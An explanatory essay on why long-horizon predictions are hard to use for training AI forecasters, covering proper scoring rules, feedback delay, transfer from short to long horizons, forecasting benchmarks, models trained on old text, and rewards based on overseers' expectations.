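# Long-term predictions that cannot be tested cheaply, and why AI systems may rely on human judgment for them

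## What makes a prediction expensive to test, and why does that matter for training AI?

AI forecasting systems, most of which are now large language models, estimate how probable future events are. Developers improve these systems by having them make predictions, waiting for the outcomes, and adjusting the systems according to how accurate the predictions were. This works well enough for questions that are settled within days or months, but badly for questions about the next twenty or fifty years, because the outcomes arrive too late to use for training. Researchers who want long-term advice from AI have therefore looked to human judgment to replace the missing outcomes.

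Suppose a public health agency has money for one of two research programmes and asks an AI system which to fund. One programme would develop a cheaper blood-pressure drug, and the other would look for a way to slow the ageing of the immune system. Most of the benefit, if there is any, will reach patients in about twenty years. The AI can answer today, but nobody will know whether it was right until long after, when the system will almost certainly be out of use. The time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right is the prediction's horizon, which in this case is about twenty years.

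### How a model learns from scored predictions

Training a model on predictions repeats the same steps. The model receives a question with a definite rule for settling it, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will fall between 84 and 85°F, and outputs a probability. The question resolves when an observed outcome settles it. A formula then turns the probability and the outcome into a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical settings that determine its output) to make outputs that were followed by high rewards more likely. When no outcome is available, the reward can come from an overseer's evaluation of the answer (an overseer is a person or group, perhaps with help from AI).

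The Dallas question comes from *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran this loop in real time. At 20:00 each day, the system gave a small language model about 500 questions that were due to resolve the next day. The model had to search the web at least once before answering each question. At 20:30 the next day, the system collected the outcomes, computed the rewards and updated the model. The researchers did this for eight days with each of three openly available models, then tested every day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over the eight days. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The run was short and the models were small, but the results show that outcomes arriving a day late can train a forecaster.

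The formula matters a good deal. The usual choice goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau to settle how to grade weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $z$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{penalty} = (p - z)^2$$

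A forecast of 70% costs $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. Lower is better, so developers put a minus sign in front and use the result as the reward. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which doubles the figures for a yes-or-no question. Both scales are still in use, and a Brier score from one paper may not be comparable with a score from another.)

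Now suppose the model's evidence supports a probability $q$ and the model reports $p$. The penalty it should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not contain $p$, so the report does not affect it. The term before it is zero when $p = q$ and positive everywhere else. With $q = 0.7$, an honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Hedging to 50% or exaggerating to 90% raises this to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls the rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, as is the case here.

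The square matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $z$, the honest 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a claim of certainty only 0.30. Training would then teach the model to claim certainty. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a milder version of the same defect. Reports of 51% and 99% both count as "yes" and get the same reward, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives overconfidence as the expected result of training this way.

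A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score for reporting its honest probability, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a forecaster's shortfall into two parts: failure to find evidence, and failure to turn the evidence it did find into the right probability. The paper also identifies a flaw in a common training algorithm, which has the model attempt each question several times and divides the rewards by their spread within that group of attempts. This division can shift the probability that training rewards most, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. In the paper's experiments, the flaw left the accuracy of the model's top choice largely unchanged but showed up in its probability scores. Developers need outcomes to compute those scores, so they use outcomes both to train the model and to detect faults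 in training.

### Why some tests cost so much

Delay is the most obvious obstacle to testing a prediction. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Sempere (2023) points out that people cannot repeatedly predict, check and improve on questions that take many years to resolve. The same holds for machines. Han and colleagues drop any question whose outcome they cannot retrieve the next evening, and they leave longer delays to future work.

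Advice that compares two options is also hard to test, because only the chosen option's outcome can be observed. If the agency funds the blood-pressure drug, it will eventually see how that programme went, but however long it waits, it will never see what the immune programme would have produced with the same money. It therefore cannot fully check the AI's comparison of the two. In an everyday example from *Narrow Decision Models*, routing a message to one unit of an organisation reveals whether that unit was the right one, but if it was not, the right one stays unknown. A funder with hundreds of grants could choose at random among applications it rates about equal and later compare the winners with the rest. This would show the average effect of funding that kind of project, but not what one particular rejected programme would have done. Sempere describes a related problem with warnings.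 A forecast of high risk may lead people to take precautions, and then nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Predictions about rare events are also hard to test, because even a long record provides little evidence about them. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe. If that is a yearly chance, the catastrophe would take fifty years to arrive on average. If one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%, then in each year without a catastrophe the first gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004 and the second gets none. The chance of twenty such years in a row is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, so after two decades of annual testing, the forecaster with the wrong belief will more likely than not have the better record. An AI that told the agency that no programme will ever lead to a breakthrough could build up a good record in the same way.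 Some rare events are also irreversible. If a new technology causes a catastrophe from which society cannot recover, the outcome comes too late to improve anybody's next forecast.

Some outcomes are hard to observe even after they happen. Suppose that in 2046 fewer people die of heart disease. Diets will have changed, other laboratories will have published, and no register records how many of the avoided deaths are due to the agency's grant. Even short-term outcomes can be hard to check. Han and colleagues used next-day questions drawn from public websites and could not retrieve an answer on schedule for about 36% of them, because sources published late or events were postponed or cancelled. Vague wording also makes predictions harder to test. "Benefit to patients" could mean lives saved, healthy years gained or hospital stays avoided, and nobody can resolve the question until someone picks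 one.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) addresses a problem similar to the agency's. It describes training models to predict which of two research ideas will succeed, partly by rewarding correct predictions. This reward requires a recorded winner for every pair of ideas, which can exist when somebody has already tried them. The agency's two programmes have no results to record yet, and they may never be fully compared.

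### Counting the rounds

Delay is the easiest of these difficulties to quantify. In each round of training, a model makes predictions, the outcomes arrive, and training updates the model. A developer who works on a forecasting system for five years has time for $5 \times 365 = 1{,}825$ successive rounds with one-day questions, but only five with one-year questions. Twenty-year questions allow no rounds at all, because the first outcomes arrive fifteen years after the project ends.

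Asking many long-term questions at once produces more outcomes to learn from, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner. The training set in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has about 50,000 questions, so questions are not scarce. One event can also provide several forecasting tasks. Ye and colleagues got 3,965 tasks from 1,028 events by having their model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. But if the agency's AI answers 50,000 twenty-year questions tonight, all 50,000 outcomes will arrive in 2046, and it will still complete no rounds of feedback within five years.

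Even in 2046, the batch would provide only one round of feedback, though a valuable one, since a training algorithm can take many steps on a large set of answers. But a model corrected for being too optimistic about new drugs may become too pessimistic about them, and finding this out would take new questions and another twenty years. The outcomes would also be correlated. One war or long recession before 2046 would move thousands of the answers in the same direction, so 50,000 questions might provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

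Staggering the questions does not shorten the delay either. A developer who asks new one-year questions every day will receive outcomes every day after the first year, but each outcome scores a forecast made by a year-old version of the model. The developer still has to wait a year to see whether a correction worked.

A better approach is to use questions that have already resolved. The model can answer one and be scored within seconds, provided that it does not already know the outcome. To ensure this, Ye and colleagues trained a model released in July 2025 on forecasts dated from August 2025 onwards, using a news archive that showed it only articles available on each forecast date. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an advantage of machines over people. People cannot practise forecasting the Soviet Union's collapse from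 the viewpoint of 1980 because they already know what happened, but a model can be trained without any text written after that date.

For twenty-year questions, though, the same precaution requires a model trained on no text from the past twenty years. Otherwise the answers may already be in its parameters, a problem that Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Somebody could build such a model, but it would lack two decades of medical knowledge, and its scores would be at best indirect evidence about the system the agency is consulting.

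### What will happen, and how good it would be

The agency needs an evaluation as well as a prediction, and the two are easy to confuse because a recommendation contains both. Suppose the AI's forecasts are as good as forecasts can be. The blood-pressure programme has an 80% chance of giving patients, most of them over seventy, 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The immune programme has a 10% chance of giving 100,000 such years to people of all ages, and will otherwise achieve nothing. The average gain is 8,000 years for the first programme and 10,000 for the second. The agency must still decide whether to accept a 90% chance of spending its money for nothing, and whether a year of healthy life should count the same at eight and at eighty.

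No event in 2046 will resolve those questions, so a scoring rule, which compares a probability with an outcome, can't be applied to them. People can argue about them and may come to agree after long thought, but the answers still depend on someone's judgment. An overseer who marks one programme as the better choice is making a prediction and an evaluation at once, so if the mark is wrong, we can't tell from it whether the prediction or the evaluation was at fault.

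There are therefore two ways to train an AI that advises the agency. The first relies on transfer, which means that a model correctly answers questions it was never trained or checked on because of what it learned from other questions. The model would train on questions about drug trials, approvals and budgets that resolve within days or months, and the agency would hope that its skill extends to predictions as far out as 2046. Results on the short-term questions can't show by themselves whether it does, and this method helps only with prediction. The second method relies on human judgment. Overseers reward the model according to the consequences they expect from its advice and how good they think those consequences would be.

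Developers have had to train on a mix of actual outcomes and human forecasts for some time. Zou and colleagues collected 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments. Half had not resolved, and some of those were about events decades away. For the unresolved questions, they proposed training on the human participants' combined forecast in place of the outcome. Their test set contains only questions that had resolved.

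## Does accuracy over short periods carry over to long ones?

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, divided the facts that people might ask an AI about into accessible and inaccessible ones. He described two mechanisms, direct checking and transfer, that make a fact accessible. His definition helps to show what it would take for accuracy on short-term questions to transfer to questions about 2046.

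### Accessible and inaccessible information

Direct checking applies when people can test a claim themselves, using other accessible facts if necessary. The agency can check a prediction about a patient's blood pressure next month by measuring it then. It can also run a randomised trial to check a claim about what a drug would do if doctors prescribed it, with some chance of error. It can't check claims about conditions that no experiment can create. Some checks are harder than others, and Christiano simplifies by asking whether people can test a claim even once during training.

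Transfer applies when the simplest model that correctly answers accessible questions also correctly answers a further question. That further answer then counts as accessible too. "Simplest" roughly means the model that training would find among the many that fit the same data. The full set of accessible facts starts with everything people can check and grows by repeatedly adding whatever those facts help to check and whatever transfers, until there is nothing new to add. All other facts are inaccessible.

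A model may still hold inaccessible information. In Christiano's example, a model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent what she is thinking, because that helps with the prediction. But people can check only what she says, and a model trained to predict her words won't necessarily describe her thoughts. Similarly, an AI that advises the agency could have learned a lot about what medical research achieves over decades and still give poor answers about it, or it could have learned nothing about it.

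Christiano wrote that he did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible. Nobody can check them during training, so they could become accessible only through transfer, and he thought transfer from short horizons to long ones was dicey.

Accuracy over short periods can carry over to long ones when the model that predicts tomorrow best is a full physical simulation. The laws of physics will be the same next year, so people can run the simulation for longer. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with the same equations they use for next month's. But even a correct simulation can fail at long range if small errors in its starting data grow. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

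A model may predict well over short periods because it has learned a shortcut that fails over longer ones. For example, assuming that the temperature will stay about the same works fairly well for tomorrow but badly for six months from now. Similar shortcuts work for many short-term questions. A drug trial that is recruiting patients today will probably still be recruiting next week, and a model can predict this without being able to predict whether the drug works.

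### Two models that agree for years

A small calculation shows how well a wrong model can do on short-term tests. Suppose that 1,000 patients take a new blood-pressure drug and that the number is growing by about 10% a year. Write $x$ for the number of patients in thousands and $t$ for the time in years. An exponential model has growth continue at the same rate for ever:

$$x(t) = e^{0.1t}$$

A logistic model has growth slow down as the number approaches a ceiling, here 100,000 patients:

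$$x(t) = \frac{100}{1 + 99e^{-0.1t}}$$

| Years from now | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.104 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 7.39 | 6.95 | 6% |
| 30 | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16% |
| 60 | 403 | 80 | 80% |

After one year the models differ by about one patient, so training on one-year questions would reward them almost equally, although one of them is wrong by a factor of five after sixty years. If developers also have to estimate the growth rate from the data, even the one-patient difference disappears, because an exponential model with a rate of 0.0989 gives the same first-year figure as the logistic one. That exponential model still predicts 379,000 patients in year sixty. Training that favours simple models would make the problem worse, because the exponential formula has one parameter fewer and would be selected. Its long-term predictions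 would then be wrong if there is a ceiling.

Asking more one-year questions about the same early stage would hardly help distinguish the models. If each count of patients has an error of 5%, a single count isn't enough to distinguish them until about year eighteen, when the gap between their predictions reaches 5%.

A developer can find out sooner which model is right by looking at a place where the drug is already common. Starting from 50,000 patients, the exponential model predicts 55,300 a year later and the logistic model predicts 52,500. The predictions still cover only one year, but they now differ by 5% because the ceiling has begun to slow growth in the logistic model. A similar process that runs faster can also help. Yeast that grows by 10% an hour goes through as much of the curve in sixty hours as the drug would in sixty years, and its growth slows as the sugar runs out. How useful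 this is as evidence about the drug depends on how alike the two processes are. Knowing what limits growth may help most. If only 100,000 people in the region have high blood pressure, a developer can reject the exponential model without waiting for the data.

Short-term questions can teach a model about the long run if they cover the causes that will determine long-run outcomes. For the blood-pressure programme, the agency could train its AI on data on older drugs at every stage of their use. It has much less data for the immune programme, because no treatment that slows the ageing of the immune system has gone through those stages.

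### Telling correct transfer from incorrect

Anyone who can read the two formulas can see which one levels off, but people can't read a large neural network this way. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) illustrates this with an imagined world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. Researchers there record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and train a model that predicts them accurately many days ahead. Flint presumes that the model has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, since these are the most compact way to predict the planets far into the future. But the researchers can't find the laws among its millions or billions of parameters. They could also train the model to explain the motion in words, but they would have no correct explanation to compare with. They would have to reward explanations for being short and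 plausible, even though such explanations could be false.

A reader who commented on Flint's post doubted that the model must have found Newton's laws. Astronomers have predicted the positions of stars since ancient times without them, so an accurate predictor may work in some other way. Two models that work differently could pass the same tests a few days ahead but differ greatly over long periods. Saturn takes about 29 years to orbit the sun, and a few hundred days cover only a small part of that. A model that had learned the laws could predict Saturn's position throughout its orbit, while one that had learned to continue the curve in its data would become increasingly wrong.

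Flint concludes that people need to look inside such systems or build them differently. Machine learning searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, whereas engineers design aeroplanes and microwave ovens by understanding how the parts work. Christiano replied that search was far outperforming design in AI, although AI systems might become good designers. Another reader pointed out that understanding a system at the start isn't enough, because once a learning system has read a book, it contains things that nobody put there by hand.

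In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a reader objected to his definition of "accessible". The reader argued that the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly might give false or misleading answers to all the others, and asked why those answers should be called accessible. Christiano replied that he meant only correct transfer. If a model's answer is that Neptune weighs 100 kg, Neptune's weight has not become accessible. It becomes accessible if the model's answer is correct, or at least if the model's answers are real evidence about the weight.

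He also gave a version that he called more formal but less correct. In this version, every question has a code, and we use the simplest function that turns the code of each accessible question into its true answer. A further question is accessible if the same function turns its code into its true answer.

The reader accepted this but thought that transfer, defined this way, would be of little help to anyone who couldn't tell whether it had happened. Without some reason to trust the model on questions they can't check, people have to doubt all its answers to those questions, including the correct ones. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the agency, which might have no good reason to act on the AI's prediction about 2046 even if that prediction were accessible in Christiano's sense.

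People could try to check one model with another. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of testing a long-term hurricane forecaster by extrapolating a trusted short-term weather forecaster. But this also relies on accuracy over short periods carrying over to long ones. It helps only if people have better reasons to trust the short-term model at long range, for instance because they can read its equations.

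A track record at increasingly long horizons would provide another kind of reason. If an AI's accuracy fell only slowly from one-month to one-year to five-year forecasts, the agency could roughly estimate its accuracy at twenty years.

### How good AI forecasters are, and at what range

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continually updated public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes others, often about one-off events, from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

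In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent evidence and combines several models' forecasts. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

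The gap between superforecasters and AI systems had closed quickly. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059 (lower is better). When the superforecasters' overall lead was 0.017, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

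The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions. To compare them, the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices they received with the questions.

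ForecastBench's timetable also limits what it can show about long-term forecasts. A new system enters the preliminary ranking after about ten days and the main ranking after 50. Dominus lists the leading entry as "Cassi-2026-05-10". If that is the date it entered, its July rank was based on less than three months of outcomes.

On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, people stayed ahead for longer. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, in which a negative score means the bots did worse. It gives a score of −11.3 for the third quarter of 2024, followed by −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. Only the −8.9 was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. Because the contests were quarterly, the questions probably looked ahead a few months at most. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still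 ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July, the blog Astral Codex Ten had extended the platform's trend line, added an allowance for specialised forecasting software, and estimated that the best AI systems were at about 31 points and the professionals at 36.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winner alone in less than 150 hours, for a few thousand dollars. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter may not be the world's best forecasters, and that the Cup looks only four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. But its author, who works with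 one of the competing AI companies, changed his mind over the past year and now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance.

All this is strong evidence of skill over weeks and months. Tests that replay past markets are quicker to run, but their horizons can be even shorter. *Hindcast* (2026), for example, dates each forecast to the day before the market closes, unless the paper's archive ends earlier.

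### Accuracy by horizon

Prophet Arena, a test that uses prediction markets, breaks AI accuracy down by the time left before an event resolves. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that both the AI models and the markets generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Some models beat the market at the longer lead times, but market prices reflected late news faster and were more accurate near the end. This is weak evidence that AI has an advantage in the long run, because the lead times only cover the period before a market closes, with bins as narrow as the last three hours. The breakdown shows how fast forecasters take in news, but provides little evidence of whether they understand changes that take decades.

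AI companies already offer forecasts over much longer periods. In the Hürriyet Daily News article *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), Dan Schwarz, a cofounder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, says customers might use such systems to help choose which medical treatments to fund, which is close to what the agency wants. Astral Codex Ten asked a similar question about how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. The system of a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording.

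The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because very different answers would have meant that at least some were wrong. But all three may have relied on the same evidence and habits of reasoning, in which case they would share any mistakes. According to FutureSearch's system, the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so even real success might be hard to demonstrate in 2040.

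Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill does not carry over fully from ordinary questions to conditional ones, even when the horizon stays the same. The agency needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a treatment is by 2046 if it funds the immune programme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

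The same article reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI year after year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case, which may work badly in a field where the past is a poor guide. Some experts disagree and consider the misses a single large error that shows up in many related questions. If this weakness is real, it is a problem for twenty-year forecasts, because the past has more time to stop being a good guide.

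Nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasters over periods of years, because competent ones haven't existed for long enough. The Hindustan Times reports that Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage in forecasts that long. His opinion is informed, but how accurate people are over such periods is a separate question.

Simulated worlds could let researchers check long-term forecasts sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes. They could also vary the forecast horizon by asking on an early turn about events hundreds of turns later. As with the yeast, though, the results are evidence about the real world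 only to the extent that the game resembles it.

### Models trained only on old text

A more direct test is to train a model only on old text and ask it to predict the decades after that text was written. Several groups have built such models, but so far they have mostly studied which facts the models have learned and the probability they assign to later events.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising each one was to the model. The measure is

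$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

where $P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model gives to the exact wording. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This is only a rough measure of how foresight seems to decline at longer horizons. A model trained on text up to 1930 will give a sentence about transistors a low probability partly because the word is new to it, whatever it would have predicted about electronics. The test also leaves out events that didn't happen. Giving a real event a high probability shows foresight only if the model gives invented alternatives lower ones. A proper test would ask for probabilities on both and compute a Brier score at each distance from 1930. Levine and colleagues plan further tests of how forecasting declines at longer horizons.

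Talkie, a language model with no knowledge of events after 1930, answers questions about the far future much as a well-read person of that year might have. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that the model described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

These tests depend on keeping later information out of the training data, which is hard. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his time in office. The 13-billion-parameter version also reproduces some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can get in because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and because later editors add introductions and footnotes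 to old books. Levine and colleagues also found that modern software for turning scanned pages into text can insert modern facts.

Leaks can also occur after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a current AI model to judge talkie's answers, and acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from the scanned books. They trained it to follow instructions using example answers built from old documents, and a program rejected any answer with words that did not appear in the source passage, apart from a short list of common function words. When they tested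 the cutoff with events from 1700 to 2025, models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed roughly level. They also designed a recall test in which a model has to explain an event and give its year. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data. They say that removing every leak from scanned historical text remains difficult.

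A few leaked facts can distort a forecasting test considerably. If a model has learned that Germany was divided, it may seem to have predicted the Cold War, and it will do better on dozens of related questions about alliances, borders and military spending. Removing the questions it can answer from memory won't fully solve this, because a leaked fact might raise the probability it gives an event from 10% to 40% even if it can't recall the event when asked directly.

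Measuring leaks is also complicated, because a model can beat random guessing without having seen the outcomes. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. They scored the answers by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen period of strong growth above a randomly chosen period of weak growth. Guessing gives 0.5. Models whose training text ended too early for them to know the answers still reached up to 0.64, because they had general expectations about dates and eras. Counting everything above 0.5 as memory would therefore mean finding leaks that weren't there. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend comparing a suspect model, on the same questions, with models that can't have seen the outcomes. By that standard, most of the modern models they tested did remember which years had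 strong growth.

The choice of questions can also reveal information about later events, even if the model's training data does not. People writing questions for a model trained on text up to 1930 know which later events mattered, so they are more likely to ask about a second world war or computing machines than about the many things that people in 1930 expected but that never happened. Researchers could reduce this problem by taking questions from predictions and debates published at the time.

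Existing tests of AI forecasters can't separate the effect of the horizon from the difficulty of the question, but models with a series of cutoff dates could. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such series, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could put the same questions about 2024 to the versions from 2004, 2014 and 2023, giving horizons of roughly twenty years, ten years and one year. If the 2004 version did nearly as well as the 2023 one on medical questions, that would be real evidence for the kind of transfer the agency hopes for.

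A poor result would be harder to interpret because these models are weak. If TypewriterLM failed to foresee the 1930s, the cause could be either the long horizon or the model's limited ability. On a standard set of easy school science questions, it got 43% right, while a modern model with about half as many parameters got 77%. TypewriterLM was trained on far less text, much of it badly transcribed, and some of the questions assume modern knowledge. Larger models may help settle this. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

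## How does human judgment enter training when outcomes come too late?

The agency can't yet count on an AI's short-term forecasting skill to extend as far as 2046, so it also has to consider the other way of training its adviser, in which people supply the reward. Christiano has argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards, has no real alternative to this for such distant consequences.

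### Putting expectations into the reward

Someone who cares only about people's health may still want an AI to support basic science, because the research could improve cancer treatment decades later. In principle, a system rewarded only for better health could discover this by trial and error, but each trial would take forty years. Breaking the work into smaller decisions doesn't help, because the reward for the first decision still arrives forty years later.

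Christiano concludes that the reward has to express what the overseer expects to happen in the long run and how good the overseer thinks that would be. In symbols:

$$R(a) = \sum_w P_H(w \mid a, o)\, V_H(w)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is whatever short-term results the overseer has seen so far, and $w$ ranges over the possible long-run outcomes. $P_H$ is the probability the overseer assigns to each outcome, and $V_H$ is the value the overseer places on it. The formula doesn't include the actual long-run outcome, so developers can compute the reward without waiting for it.

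Suppose a panel of doctors and economists acts as the agency's overseer and counts every year of healthy life equally. With the forecasts from the earlier example, the AI gets a reward of 8,000 for recommending the blood-pressure programme and 10,000 for recommending the immune programme, which has a 10% chance of adding 100,000 healthy years. The panel can calculate these rewards immediately, so training can start without waiting for the programmes' outcomes.

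The panel doesn't have to score the recommendation tonight, though. Christiano points out that developers can carry out the action first and show the overseer its early results, since any data they could use in training can also go to the overseer. Say the agency funds the immune programme, and after a year a pilot study finds that older volunteers respond better to vaccines. The panel believes that 60% of programmes that eventually succeed produce a result like this, and 20% of those that fail. Its probability of success rises from 10% to

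$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 25\%$$

and the reward rises to 25,000. Had the pilot found nothing, the probability would have fallen to about 5% and the reward to about 5,300. A reward computed on the first day contains only the panel's opinion. After a year it also contains a fact about the world, and training can teach the AI to recognise programmes that tend to produce such facts. This costs a year per round of training, and the weight of the fact still depends on the panel's 60% and 20%, which are themselves judgments about the long run.

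The panel may also be unsure what is good, and then its answer can depend on the unit it uses to measure value. Suppose it can't choose between two ethical views. On the first, the blood-pressure programme is better by the equivalent of \$10 million. On the second, the immune programme is better by the equivalent of \$500 million, a figure that is so large only because this view puts a low value on money. If the panel averages the two in dollars, the result will strongly favour the immune programme for that reason alone. Christiano suggests using a unit whose worth varies little between the views, such as a mixture of money and people's time.

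### Comparing two actions instead of scoring each

A panel that scores the state of the world in 2046 will make large errors. In Christiano's example, an overseer judges whether a cup of coffee is good for Alice by estimating how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtracting. Both estimates are so rough that the difference is nearly all noise.

Suppose the AI proposes two versions of the blood-pressure programme, one for a daily pill and one for a weekly pill. The daily version is in fact worth 8,000 healthy years and the weekly one 8,500. The panel scores them on different days, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3,000. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of

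$$\sqrt{3000^2 + 3000^2} \approx 4{,}240$$

which is more than eight times the true difference of 500. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the better version gets the higher score only about 55% of the time.

Most of that error comes from things that affect both versions equally, such as how common heart disease will be in 2046. A panel that compares the two versions directly, asking only what a weekly pill would add, can ignore these. If the remaining error has a standard deviation of 400, the panel picks the better version about 89% of the time. To do as well with separate scores, it would have to average more than 110 scores for each version, with independent errors.

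The gain is this large because the two versions have so much in common. The blood-pressure and immune programmes share much less, and most of what could go wrong with one is unrelated to the other, so little of the error would cancel when they are compared. Comparison therefore helps least with the choice between these programmes, which is where the agency most needs help. Christiano only hopes that an overseer's error will depend on how different two actions are rather than on the total stakes.

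Comparisons also work when the overseer's preferences don't fit on a single scale. Christiano imagines two AI systems that each propose an action. The overseer states how much better one is than the other, and whatever one system gains the other loses:

$$C(a, a') = -C(a', a)$$

Suppose the panel prefers cancer research to vaccines, vaccines to heart research, and heart research to cancer research, all equally strongly. No set of scores can represent these preferences, but the game still has a solution, in which each system proposes each option a third of the time. In general, neither system will settle on an action that the overseer finds clearly worse than another that system could propose.

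Comparison is harder to combine with early results, because the agency can fund only one of the two programmes and the panel has to guess what the other's pilot study would have found. Christiano accepts the noise this guess adds, because reinforcement learning has to work despite noise of this kind anyway.

### The overseer's ceiling

Christiano concedes that an AI that learns from an overseer's expectations will reason about the long run no better than the overseer does. If the overseers are people, training will produce human-level reasoning about distant consequences and about what is good.

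The agency could lose a lot this way. Suppose the AI has learned enough biology to correctly give the immune programme a 10% chance of success, but the panel gives it 2%. The panel then values the programme at 2,000 healthy years and the blood-pressure programme at 8,000. Training therefore rewards the AI for recommending the blood-pressure programme instead of using its better knowledge of biology.

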